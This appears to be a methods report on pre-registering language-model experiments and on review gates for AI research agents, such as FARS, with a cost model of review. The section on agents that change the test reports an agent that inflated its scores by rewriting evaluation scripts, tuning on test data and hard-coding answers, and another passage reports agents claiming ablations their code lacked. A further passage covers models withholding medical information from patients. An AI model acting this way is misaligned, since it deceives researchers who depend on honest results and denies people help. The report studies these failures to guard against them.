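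| Retries | Keep the first answer, or ask again if a program cannot read it | 2 |
| Refusals | Exclude them, count them as wrong, or ask again | 3 |
| Judge | Either of two models that grade answers | 2 |
| Metric | Average score, share of answers above a pass mark, or share of wins against another model | 3 |

Each option can go with any option from the other rows, so the researcher has

3 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,620

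versions of the experiment to choose from.

The way a researcher scores refusals can change the conclusion. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses the other 20. If the researcher counts refusals as errors, the model's accuracy is 60%. If she excludes them, it is 60/80, or 75%. If she asks the refused questions again and the model gets nine of them right, it is 69%. She could defend any of these rules, so she should choose one before she knows how often the model refuses.

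Some entries in Vaccaro's catalogue are easier to miss. A researcher can allow the agent more words or more attempts in one condition than in another, which may change its strategy as well as its score. She can also let it remember earlier trials, choose which tools it has, or move an instruction from the user's message to the system prompt (the instructions given before a conversation starts).

Vaccaro's simulation of 2,430 specifications tested for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number that the person has just seen. The specifications combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true value, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. On the index used, 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where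 estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

A researcher could therefore test nine models and report only that three of them, from different companies, all show human-like anchoring. This would look like a robustness check, but readers would not know that she had tried six other models and had 84 possible sets of three to choose from.

The simulation probably overstates a typical researcher's freedom. Each specification uses only one estimation question, and a model that can already answer that question correctly is unlikely to shift towards an anchor. Some of the spread may therefore come from real differences between questions. A researcher who averaged over all five would have 486 specifications to choose from, and their results would probably span a narrower range. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models are prone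 to anchoring.

### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro proposes a registration form for these experiments. On it, researchers give the exact model identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", along with the sampling settings and the limits on output length, time and retries. For a model on a company's server, they also give the access date, because providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For a downloadable model, they give a hash of the weights. They include every prompt word for word, since small changes in format can affect the answers.

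The researcher must also disclose how many prompts she tried in the pilot, which models she tested and whether any early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts is legitimate, but she may have kept the one that happened to produce the expected pattern. Disclosure gives readers reason to be more cautious, but it doesn't undo that selection, and they have to trust her count. A complete log of her requests to the model would be better evidence, and testing the chosen prompt on new questions would be better still.

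The researcher labels each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory. For the confirmatory ones, she also states how she will handle malformed answers, refusals, a judge model's refusal to grade an answer, and disagreements between two judges.

A researcher who wants to show that a result is robust has to list all the models, prompts and settings in advance and report the results for every one. She can also register a whole set of specifications with a rule for combining them. In the invented example, she might test all 15 combinations of version and prompt, fix the other choices, and register that the claim fails if the effect disappears in more than three combinations. This partly answers the objection that any single specification is arbitrary, although she still chooses the set.

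Some experiments need adjusting after a pilot run, and the template allows this if the researcher writes the branching rules in advance. In Vaccaro's example, if the model's accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context. If accuracy is above 90%, she switches to harder questions from a backup set. A reviewer should ask what happens if accuracy is still below 20% after the change, because without a limit on adjustments, the researcher could keep changing the test until she liked the result.

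### Registering in two parts

Hofman and colleagues designed their two-part form, published in 2023, for researchers who train a model to predict something, such as who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The researcher completes the first part before training. It covers the research question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the training and test data, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. Before completing it, she may check the data for missing or miscoded values, but not for relations between the inputs and the outcome.

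The researcher can then train and compare models as she likes. Before opening the test data, she completes the second part of the pre-registration, recording the final method, its settings and random seed, and any changes to the first part. She also states whether she has already accessed the test data. Registering in two parts suits predictive modelling because training often reveals problems nobody could have foreseen, so a single plan written before training would be either vague or wrong.

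Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 inputs. Beforehand, they received a copy of the data with the outcomes shuffled, so they could study each variable without learning what predicted depression.

Several students treated the first part as a list of options and had to be reminded to commit to one. One wanted to register two versions, one that predicted categories and one that predicted a number. Another registered a plan to fill in missing values with the average and kept to it, even after deciding that the most common value would be better.

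Five of the six saw benefits, and four said pre-registration could reduce the machine learning equivalent of p-hacking (varying an analysis until it gives the wanted result). All six named obstacles, including the extra time, a possible loss of creativity and the difficulty of choosing the best metric in advance. One said a researcher could depart from the plan without anyone noticing, and another suggested logging data preparation and training automatically.

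When interviewers asked the students what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three described steps that would reuse the test data. They had just completed a form meant to prevent this, so the form alone may not teach researchers why they should open the test data only once. The study was small, its designers were present to remind the students of the rules, and it had no comparison group. It can't measure how much the form improves results, though it does show where people get confused.

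Someone evaluating an existing language model could adapt the two parts. They would register the research question and the metric before trying prompts on practice questions, then register the final prompt and judge before opening the real test questions.

### Registering before the model exists

Unlike a psychologist who registers a study before recruiting participants, a researcher who registers a test of an existing language model may already have the results. In Vaccaro's template, the researcher is asked to confirm that data collection has not begun, but nobody else can easily check this.

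*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current large language models (LLMs), then register the full method and a rule for which future models are eligible. They then run the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released after registration.

A later model release works as unseen data because the researcher cannot have tried her prompts on it and kept the ones that work. Also, a prompt that pushes one model towards the wanted answer often does not affect the next model in the same way. This second reason is weaker because successive models can share quirks, and the study set out to measure how often they do.

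The rule for which models are eligible has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting thresholds for measures such as price, benchmark scores and the rate of unusable answers. Without such a rule, a researcher could reject an inconvenient model as unsuitable and wait for another.

They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the true answer:

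- Models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. The researchers assumed that people had written all of them, because they predate widely available language models. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written.
- Models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. There had been no diet in between, and the second day was lower in about half of the pairs. A hack was a configuration that chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

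Thomas and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in eleven configurations, which varied the prompt, the sampling settings and whether the model received items singly or ten at a time. One prompt described the supposed diet intervention as promising. They froze the plan on 25 March 2026 and later tested six new models.

Across all 20 models, 17 of the 23 hacks in the review task failed on the next model with usable output (74%, 95% interval 54% to 88%). In the diary task, 32 of 44 failed (73%, 95% interval 58% to 84%). At least 60% still failed when the imaginary researcher chose her configuration strategically, for example by registering the one with the most extreme result on the current model.

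The registered test used Grok 4.20, which xAI released six days after the plan was frozen. Seven configurations had worked on the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the interval for this failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

The seven hacks came from GPT 5.4, which was not among the pilot models listed in the registration because it had come out shortly before. Thomas and colleagues say that this does not affect the confirmatory analysis, but the choice of GPT 5.4 does determine which hacks they counted. Five configurations had worked on the next most recent model, GPT 5.3 Chat, and none of them worked on Grok 4.20, so the conclusion is the same with either model. A plan should still name the earlier model or give a rule for choosing it.

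### What the diary and review tasks show

The threshold in the diary task was low. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that a result had to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of their 184 usable results did, so most of these hacks would not have given a dishonest researcher a significant finding.

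The researchers' table of results also shows that a hack on one model hardly predicted a hack on the next. Of the 184 usable results, 44 (24%) crossed the 53% threshold. When a configuration had crossed it on one model, it crossed it on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%). Many of the hacks were probably chance results, which the researchers could have identified by testing the same model on new diaries.

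The review task gives better evidence that testing a new model adds information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11% to 13% of the reviews as AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, but none when it received them one at a time. The next models with usable output labelled none of the batched reviews as AI-written, so the effect looks specific to Sonnet 4.6, and testing only new reviews might not have revealed this.

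However, the plain batch format had also crossed the threshold on the two preceding models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher who had registered the format after testing Gemini 3 Flash would have gotten another false result on the next release. She could guard against shared quirks by requiring the finding to hold on two or three later models from different companies.

A researcher who waits for a new model still needs a registered plan. On Grok 4.20, five of the 22 combinations of task and configuration crossed their thresholds, so a researcher who searched through them after the model's release could still have found a false result. She might also register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. Registries partly prevent this by blocking near-duplicates or making every plan public after a set period.

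Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next model in the study. The protocol also seems to preserve real findings. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, testing the next model detected the effect about as often as retesting the same model.

The protocol's main limitation is that it only works for questions about language models in general, or about whichever model comes next. Someone who needs to know whether a particular existing model is safe can't test a later one instead.

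### IatroBench and its deviations

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) pre-registered an evaluation of whether six named, existing models withhold medical information that people need. In one scenario, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired is running out of a sedative and asks how to reduce the dose safely. In a matched version, a psychiatrist asks about such a patient. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a dose-reduction schedule to the psychiatrist but not to the patient.

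The main run had 60 scenarios and ten answers per model to each, or 3,600 in all. The main measure is an omission score from 0 (the answer gives the user a workable way forward) to 4 (it doesn't engage at all). Gringras registered eight hypotheses before the main run and reports five as supported, one as partly supported and two as unsupported. The paper lists the registered method beside what was actually done, and the differences are large:

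| Registered | Done |
|---|---|
| Structured scores for every answer in the main run | Structured scores for 245 of the 3,600 answers |
| No pilot data in the main analyses | 540 of the 785 structured scores came from a pilot run |
| For the first hypothesis, average the scores within each scenario and exclude empty answers | Each answer counted separately, and empty answers received the worst score |
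| Revise the scoring instructions if the scorer's agreement with physicians is below 0.60 | Check not run |
| No system prompt | A generic system prompt |

The deviation in the third row changed a result. The first hypothesis was that every model's typical omission score would be above 0.5. All six models passed easily in the analysis as run, but only five passed under the registered rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 missed significance, with a p-value of 0.08.

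GPT-5.2 returned no text in 18 of its 125 scored answers. Counting each of these as a 4 raised its average from 0.64 to 1.13. This scoring is defensible because an empty answer does not help a patient, but the registered rule is better here because it avoids mixing deliberate withholding with failures that the study's token limit may have caused. In the main run, 85 of GPT-5.2's 86 empty answers had used all 2,048 tokens allowed, so the model may have run out of tokens before producing any visible text.

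Readers can see the difference because the registration specified how to treat empty answers and Gringras published both results. Without the registration, scoring empty answers as 4 would have looked like an ordinary decision.

The missing check on the scorer matters more. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the structured scores and was also one of the six models under test. Gringras had a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, score all the answers with different instructions. Both sets of scores showed that, on average, models withheld more from patients than from doctors, but they differed on which models did so. On Claude's own answers, the gap between patients and doctors was 0.65 points in Claude's scoring and 0.06 in Gemini's. On Llama 4's answers, it was 0.38 in Claude's scoring and 0.83 in Gemini's. The figures come from partly different samples of answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

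Two physicians graded 100 answers using the instructions given to Gemini, and they agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Only seven of those answers also had structured scores. Claude gave the seven an average of 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Different instructions probably account for part of the gap, because Gemini's capped the score at 1 for any answer that offered at least one workable option. Seven answers are too few to show which scorer is right, so the claim that models withhold information is better supported than the size of the effect or the ranking of the models.

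The plan could have helped by requiring the physicians to check the structured scorer on a small sample, and allowing the main run only if the scorer passed. It could also have required that, before collecting any answers, the researcher have enough money and access to score them all.

A reviewer might also have questioned some of the hypotheses. The third was that models with more safety training would show larger gaps between patients and doctors. As planned, Gringras tested this on five models, so the rank correlation had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. It was 0.10, which is little evidence for or against the hypothesis. The eighth was that all the models would make few harmful statements. Gringras calls it "partially supported", even though only three of the six models met the registered criterion.

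The first hypothesis was also easier to confirm than it looks. Gringras kept a scenario only if it had triggered cautious behaviour in at least four models during the pilots, so a later finding that models are often too cautious in those scenarios is partly a result of that selection. Selecting scenarios this way is reasonable for building a difficult benchmark, and Gringras says that the paper's figures apply only to such scenarios.

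### What evaluation reports record

A registration is useful to readers only if they can find it and compare it with the run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system that collects more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and shows what information is missing from each. Its reporting framework draws on 52 papers about evaluation and interviews with people who run or use evaluations.

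The framework includes preregistration among the things an evaluator should document. It also covers whether the conclusions follow from decision criteria set in advance, and whether the evaluator ran the test on earlier versions of the model without reporting it. For plans that have to stay secret, it suggests a verifiable commitment, such as publishing a hash.

The cards themselves cover much less of this. Reuel and colleagues included only information that usually appears in publications, and they leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. Each card has a field for a link to a registration, but the field is empty throughout the collection. Some evaluations may still be registered, because the system fills most fields automatically from other databases, and perhaps none of those databases records registrations.

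Even with a plan to compare against, readers often couldn't check whether the evaluator had followed it, because many test settings go unreported. The temperature is missing for 93.9% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the limit on output length for 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both developers and outside evaluators, developers reported none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and outside evaluators reported about 17% of them.

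### Registration in safety testing

IatroBench shows that a single researcher can publicly register a safety evaluation. Public examples from government institutes, independent testing organisations and AI developers are much harder to find, and it is unclear how many of these organisations keep dated plans privately. The review by Reuel and colleagues includes two papers on evaluation methods from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A published method describes how an institute tests models in general, but a registration would also state what the institute expects from a particular test and which result would count as dangerous.

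Evaluators sometimes have a fair reason not to publish a full plan in advance. A plan to test whether a model helps with making weapons could itself be hazardous, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model on them. Evaluators could instead publish a hash of the plan, give the full plan to a trusted outsider, and release the harmless parts with the results.

Safety testers could also adapt the idea of registering for the next model. An institute or outside evaluator often has to wait for a developer to grant access to an unreleased model. If it registers its prompts, scoring rules and danger threshold before it gets access, it cannot have tuned them to that model. The developer can query its own model throughout, so it would have to register earlier, before the version it plans to release has finished training. If it trains the model further after seeing the results, it should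 report the first results alongside any later ones.

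## Gates for experiments run by AI agents

An AI agent can write experiment plans faster than people can read them or most labs can run them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents have made hypotheses easy to generate across science, while testing them remains slow and expensive. AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but they still need GPUs and someone to check the results. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about agents that study the insides of models, Tan said that by 2025 the difficulty had shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work.

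### Agents that change the test

An agent that runs an experiment usually reports on it too. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *FARS* that such an agent may add experiments that nobody requested, change its criteria for success, or declare success on incomplete results. These problems are hard to detect afterwards if the agent's own report is the main evidence of what it did.

In a pilot study in *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 12 tasks from published scientific benchmarks, along with the original code and data, and asked it to improve on the reported scores. The agent inflated its score on five of the tasks. Its methods included scoring only a favourable part of the test set, using test data to choose settings, rewriting the evaluation script and writing the final answers directly into the code. Zhong and colleagues do not assume bad intent,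 since official repositories often lack a clear metric or a fixed test set.

In the main experiments, the agent improving the model no longer had access to the test data. A second agent scored the model on that data, and a third searched the logs for cheating and found none. A registered decision rule needs similar protection, such as LoopTitan's protected files.

### A proposal's path through FARS

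FARS, which a team at Analemma built, is a system of AI agents that produces complete AI research papers without human help along the way. Suppose one of its agents proposes that a small language model learns mathematics better if it sees the easiest problems first. (The proposal is invented, but the steps are real.)

The proposal must contain a single hypothesis, an experimental design and criteria for success. The experiment must also fit a fixed compute budget and need no human labelling. One agent argues against weak ideas early, and another accepts the finished proposal, rejects it or asks for revisions. If the drafts keep failing, a "circuit breaker" ends the loop and sends the best draft forward anyway.

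A planning agent then turns the proposal into an ordered list: set up the software, run the baselines, run the main experiments, decide whether the idea worked, and analyse the result further. A program checks the list's format and order. It would catch a plan that put the analysis before the main experiments, but not one that compared the easy-first model with a badly trained baseline.

For each item on the list, the experiment agent looks at the available models and data and writes a detailed execution plan. A separate reviewer agent compares this plan with the proposal. If the proposal specifies three test sets and the plan uses one, the reviewer should send the plan back. The experiment agent revises the plan until the reviewer approves it, and only then runs the experiment. Afterwards, a program checks that the outputs are complete, so FARS does not rely only on the agent's claim that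 it has finished.

After the main experiments, FARS checks whether the results support the hypothesis. If easy-first training made no difference, for example, the system does not use more compute to find out which problems benefited most. It can still write up the negative result. One of its better-rated papers reported that a proposed shortcut for sorting a model's input did not work.

The reviewer of the execution plan checks only whether it follows the proposal, so a faithful plan for a badly designed experiment passes. Because revisions continue until approval, this gate improves plans but rarely, if ever, stops them. Only the check after the main experiments can save substantial compute. Tang and colleagues report no rejection rates for any gate, so it is unclear how often the reviewer asked for changes or how many projects skipped the further analysis.

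### What FARS produced

FARS produced 166 papers in its first public run, which lasted 417 hours, used a cluster of 160 GPUs, and cost about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper. Tang and colleagues supplied nine starting topics, but 94 of the papers were on topics the system found on its own.

Volunteer researchers with access to the code, logs and raw results wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. The average rating was 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 means acceptance, and nobody gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer.

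About 93% of the reviews criticised the experiments, often for covering too few datasets or domains (47% of reviews) or using weak baselines (30%). FARS is meant to produce short papers, and the review standard did not penalise brevity, but many reviewers still found the evidence insufficient for the main claim. A reviewer could have noticed a narrow test or a weak baseline in the plan, before the experiment used any compute.

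In 39 of the 140 papers, at least one reviewer recorded an integrity violation, such as results that did not match the logs or a method that did not match the code. Some of these faults may have arisen later, when other agents wrote the papers. Tang and colleagues do not compare FARS with a version without gates, so the number of faults the gates prevented cannot be determined from their results.

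### Agents without an outside reviewer

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent redesign an image-recognition model over ten weeks. The agent tested roughly 100 changes, one at a time, using about 150 jobs and 2,400 GPU-hours. Zhong and colleagues gave their agents 12 hours and eight GPUs per task. In some runs, they also gave the agents written instructions that included a step called "register and calibrate". The table compares both setups with FARS.

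| | FARS | Ten-week study | Register and calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent writes before a run | Hypothesis, design, criteria for success and detailed steps | Motivation, related literature, the change and its budget | Hypothesis, reasons, metrics and expected running time |
| Who reviews it | Separate agents | Nobody | The agent itself |
| What happens after the result | Further analysis only if the evidence supports the hypothesis | Keep the change if the score improves, otherwise undo it | Submit the best model found |

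The rule in the ten-week study did not account for noise. In one stretch of 29 experiments, the agent kept six changes, with an average gain of 0.17 percentage points. Its brief suggested testing several random seeds, but the agent never proposed this on its own, so some of the gains may have been luck. A lucky run also raises the score that the next change must beat, which can make the agent reject a real improvement.

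The agent became cautious as well. Its first change added a standard component missing from the starting model and accounted for about 80% of the total gain on the first benchmark. Later, it mostly adjusted whatever had worked last. In the final phase, it kept only two of 18 changes. After the more successful of these, it tried five close variants in a row, and all failed. During this stretch, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another close variant.

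Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the keep-or-undo rule, although they studied only one run and had nothing to compare it with. A reviewer who read the whole log could have refused the third or fourth variant and asked for a different kind of idea.

The register-and-calibrate step is meant to counter such caution before the first experiment. After a literature review, the agent writes an entry for each ambitious idea, with a hypothesis in the form "if X, then Y, because Z". It then considers whether an expert would find the idea surprising and whether the idea is just a change of settings. If it is just a change of settings, the agent must replace it with something bolder. These checks test how ambitious a plan is, but not whether it is sound. The published summary of the step mentions no requirement for a threshold, a control for a rival explanation, or a result that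 would count against the idea.

Zhong and colleagues combined registration with instructions for managing experiments and an hourly self-check. With these additions, the average improvement over the published models rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The effect of registration alone is unknown because these figures cover all the added instructions. Most of the figures also come from single runs, and results can vary widely between runs. On the task where Opus improved most, it reached 91% with the instructions, while four runs without them ranged from 29% to 65%.

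### Whether an AI reviewer can judge a hypothesis

Agents can produce plans faster than people can review them, so many systems use another AI as the reviewer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that checks of whether a hypothesis is testable tend to examine its surface form, meaning whether it is specific, could in principle be false, and names something measurable. The checks do not usually cover whether the agent has chosen a comparison that would settle the question.

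The hypothesis "Training on easy problems first will raise the test score by 2 points" would pass such a check. But if the agent also trains the easy-first model for longer, the extra training could explain the gain. Ding and colleagues write that independent checks for confounds, meaning other differences that could explain a result, are close to absent. This is their reading of the literature, not a count, but it fits the complaints about FARS.

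AI reviewers may also be too generous. Kanke cites *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that language models are strongly biased towards approval when judging the soundness of research proposals. Tang and colleagues found a similar tendency with finished papers, where an AI reviewer gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00 and human reviewers gave them 3.23. But the AI reviewer scored only 1.8% of the papers at 6 or above, while human reviewers scored 11.4% that high, so lowering all the AI reviewer's scores by a fixed amount would not make it agree with people.

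Finding out whether a reviewer rejects good experiments requires running the rejected ones. Kanke did this with the 415 small experiments whose registration form appears earlier in this report. Six models each proposed five experiments for every paper they read, once as a single agent and once as a team. Before any experiment ran, the proposing agent estimated the probability that each experiment would meet its registered threshold and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all the experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

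The AI judges rated 194 of the experiments (47%) as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agents' rankings were of limited use for finding the best experiments. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent wrote first would have worked about as well. The top-ranked experiment did better by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. Agents tended to write obvious experiments first and then rank their experiments in roughly the order they wrote them.

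Their forecasts were better. Kanke measured these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the experiment meets its threshold and 0 if it does not. If an agent gives a 70% chance to an experiment that succeeds, the score for that forecast is

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09,

and lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers had succeeded scored 0.240.

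A gate should not approve only the experiments most likely to succeed, because half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. The agents tended to rank likely successes higher, as 47% of their first choices met their thresholds, compared with 29% of their last choices.

All the quality ratings came from models, and the auditors had already seen the results when they judged an experiment's value. Human experts might have chosen different favourites.

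### Failures in automated interpretability

A good plan is of little use if the agent's code does something else. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *MechEvalAgent*, built a set of AI evaluators that check interpretability research against its code. The researchers tried the evaluators on an agent's attempt to repeat a well-known circuit study, an agent's open-ended study of how a model represents sarcasm, and a project by human researchers.

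The evaluators found that an agent had reported ablations its code did not contain, and that some claims of causal evidence rested on checks without any intervention. Tan describes a "validation" that only looked up whether a component was on a list of components. Such a check can pass even if the component does nothing in the model. These are case studies, so they do not show how common the failures are.

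MechEvalAgent examines research after the experiments have run, but a gate could apply some of its checks earlier. For example, a reviewer could run the proposed ablation on one prompt and check that the activations change as intended. This takes little compute and would reveal if the ablation was planned but never implemented.

The evaluators need restrictions too. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a paper about the same system, reports that early versions risked modifying the files they were evaluating. The system's developers restricted access to the files and tracked changes with version control. They also had a separate agent check the results of each attempted replication, in case the evaluator had invented them.

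### How independent the reviewer should be

The simplest arrangement uses the same model to propose and review experiments, but the reviewer may then share the proposer's blind spots. In Kanke's study, agents' rankings agreed more with those of judges from the same provider than with those of judges from other providers. Approval from a closely related model is therefore weaker evidence that a plan is good. Using a reviewer from a different provider solves only part of the problem, because the judges in general tended to favour obvious experiments and those written first.

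The choice of auditor model seems to matter less for detecting blatant cheating. Zhong and colleagues had auditors from three model families examine the same 40 runs, and all three found no cheating. Each auditor also caught all five known cases of cheating from the pilot study. But a hard-coded answer is easier to recognise than a missing control, so this result does not show that the auditors could review an experimental design.

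A fresh session that sees only the plan cannot be swayed by the proposer's earlier reasoning. Kanke gave a new instance of each model the original paper and the five registrations, but not the proposer's reasoning, forecasts or literature search. The new instances' forecasts were about as accurate as the proposer's, whose Brier score was better by 0.006 (95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse). A reviewer may therefore lose little by seeing only the registration, at least when it is complete enough for another agent to build the experiment from it.

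Kanke also averaged the forecasts of judges from all six models. The average scored 0.179, compared with the proposers' 0.192, but the best single judge did as well as the average. These results concern forecasting and do not show whether a fresh session or a panel would find a confound that the proposer missed.

There is less evidence about human approvers. LoopTitan reserves the main decisions for its researchers, but its results do not show whether an AI reviewer would have decided differently. In the ten-week study, people changed the agent's tools and instructions between phases and sometimes told it to be bolder, but they did not approve individual experiments. Kanke cites an assessment of four leading AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR saw no sign that any of them let agents choose research directions or allocate budgets. This suggests that humans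 still usually approve large commitments, but not that their approval leads to better experiments.

Human judgement is also inconsistent. Among FARS papers with at least two reviewers, 24% had highest and lowest ratings that differed by 4 points or more. Kanke suggests a more direct comparison, in which agents and human researchers each divide the same budget among experiments. Running every proposal afterwards, including the unfunded ones, would also show how many good experiments each approver had turned down.

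## When review is worth its cost

Even a good review process takes reviewers' time, delays researchers, and sometimes rejects an experiment that the lab should have run. Whether the compute it saves justifies this depends mainly on how much a run costs and how well the reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones.

### A simple cost model

The following cost model is this reference's own, and its figures are invented. It compares a lab that reviews every proposal with a lab that runs them all. The gate's average gain per proposal is

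(1 − p) × t × C − p × f × (V − C) − r.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of proposals worth running | 0.3 |
| C | Cost of a run | $2,000 |
| V | Value of the result of a good run | $10,000 |
| t | Share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects | 0.5 |
| f | Share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects | 0.1 |
| r | Cost of reviewing one proposal, including the delay | $300 |

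Suppose the lab receives 100 proposals for experiments that cost $2,000 each. Seventy would produce worthless results, and the reviewer rejects 35 of these, which saves $70,000. The other 30 would each produce $10,000 of value, or $8,000 after costs. The reviewer rejects three of them, so the lab loses $24,000. Reviewing all 100 proposals costs $30,000. Review therefore gains the lab $16,000, or $160 per proposal.

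If a run costs only $20, rejecting bad proposals saves just $7 per proposal. Lost good runs cost about $299 and the review costs $300, so the gate loses about $592 per proposal. The break-even cost of a run is

C = (r + p × f × V) / ((1 − p) × t + p × f) = 600 / 0.38 ≈ $1,580.

At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, this is about 630 GPU-hours. The break-even point moves a lot when one of the other figures changes:

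| Change to the example | Break-even cost of a run |
|---|---|
| None | $1,580 |
| Review is free | $790 |
| The reviewer rejects no good proposals | $860 |
| The reviewer rejects 20% of good proposals | $2,200 |
| The reviewer rejects only 25% of bad proposals | $2,930 |
| 60% of proposals are worth running | $3,460 |
| A good result is worth $50,000 | $4,740 |

Even free review isn't worthwhile for runs that cost less than $790, because the reviewer still rejects some good proposals. This matters for labs that want to replace human reviewers with AI agents. A free reviewer who rejected 20% of good proposals would have a break-even point of about $1,460, only slightly lower than that of a paid reviewer who rejects 10%.

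### Estimating the terms

A lab could try to estimate p from its past experiments, but it shouldn't count every negative result as a bad proposal. For example, Marin tested a published method for carrying settings over from small models to large ones and concluded that it was "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". The result was negative, but the experiment answered its question. In Kanke's study, AI judges rated 47% of the agents' experiments as sound, valuable and new, which would be a rough value of p for small experiments proposed by AI.

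The reviewer's error rates are harder to estimate because nobody learns what a rejected experiment would have found. The lab could estimate them by running a random tenth of its rejected proposals. In the example, this would cost about $76 per proposal, nearly half of what the gate gains. The lab would also need about 1,000 proposals to find three that the reviewer had wrongly rejected, so a small lab will probably still have to guess f.

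The cost of a run should include staff time. The truth-direction test used less than one GPU-hour, but if a researcher needs a week to build and analyse it, at a cost of $3,000, the gate saves a net $540 or so. If an AI agent does the same work in an hour, the gate loses money again. A rule that requires review only above a certain number of GPU-hours will miss experiments that mostly use people's time.

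Waiting for review does little harm if the researcher has other work and other jobs can use the machines, but it wastes compute when a reserved cluster stands idle. Marin had 768 chips for its 535-billion-parameter model, so one idle day would have lost 18,432 chip-hours. A lab can avoid much of this idle time by reviewing the next experiment while the current one runs.

### Better designs and fewer false results

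The formula allows a reviewer only to accept or reject, but reviewers also improve designs. Suppose the reviewer finds a fault in 10% of the bad proposals, all of which would otherwise have gone ahead, and the researchers fix it. Each of these runs costs the same as before but now produces a result worth $10,000. The gate gains another

0.7 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $700 per proposal,

which is more than four times the original gain of $160. It would even make the gate worthwhile for $20 runs.

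But this overstates the benefit for cheap runs. A researcher who gets a useless result for $20 can often see what went wrong and run a corrected version the next day. Review adds the full $10,000 only if she would never have noticed the mistake herself. In Merin's work on unwritten sums, a reviewer's comment after the first study led to a better second one, so getting the comment late meant an extra study and some lost time.

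The formula also leaves out the harm from false results. A bad run can produce a convincing number that other people build on. For $20 runs, the gate would break even if each bad run it stopped would otherwise have caused an average of about $1,700 in later waste, for example because one in ten led to a useless $17,000 project. That much waste is plausible for an evaluation that decides whether a company releases a model, but much less plausible for a quick look at one attention head.

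Registration without required review provides some of this protection and takes none of a reviewer's time. But a researcher who writes a plan alone may miss a control that a reviewer would have asked for.

### Small runs before a large one

In the example, runs that cost more than about $3,870 lose money even with the gate, because too many bad runs still pass it. The lab needs better evidence before it approves a run that expensive, and much smaller runs can sometimes provide it.

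Developers of language models use scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its data or the compute used in training. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a common form, written here with K for compute:

L(K) = L∞ + A × K^(−α).

L∞ is a floor that more compute cannot lower. A and α determine how far the loss starts above the floor and how quickly it falls. Researchers fit these numbers to small runs and use them to predict the loss of a large one. For example, suppose the floor is 1.5, α is 0.15 and the largest small run has a loss of 2.3, which is 0.8 above the floor. A run with 300 times as much compute should reach

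1.5 + 0.8 × 300^(−0.15) ≈ 1.84.

Marin registered a forecast of this kind for Delphi, a series of language models trained with one recipe at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ arithmetic operations. The largest has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. According to the page for one of the smaller models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss and used 300 times less compute than training that model. Hall describes the result as predicting models 300 times larger. The 300-fold figure may therefore compare the largest model with only the largest of the small runs, and the small runs together may have used more than a 300th of its compute.

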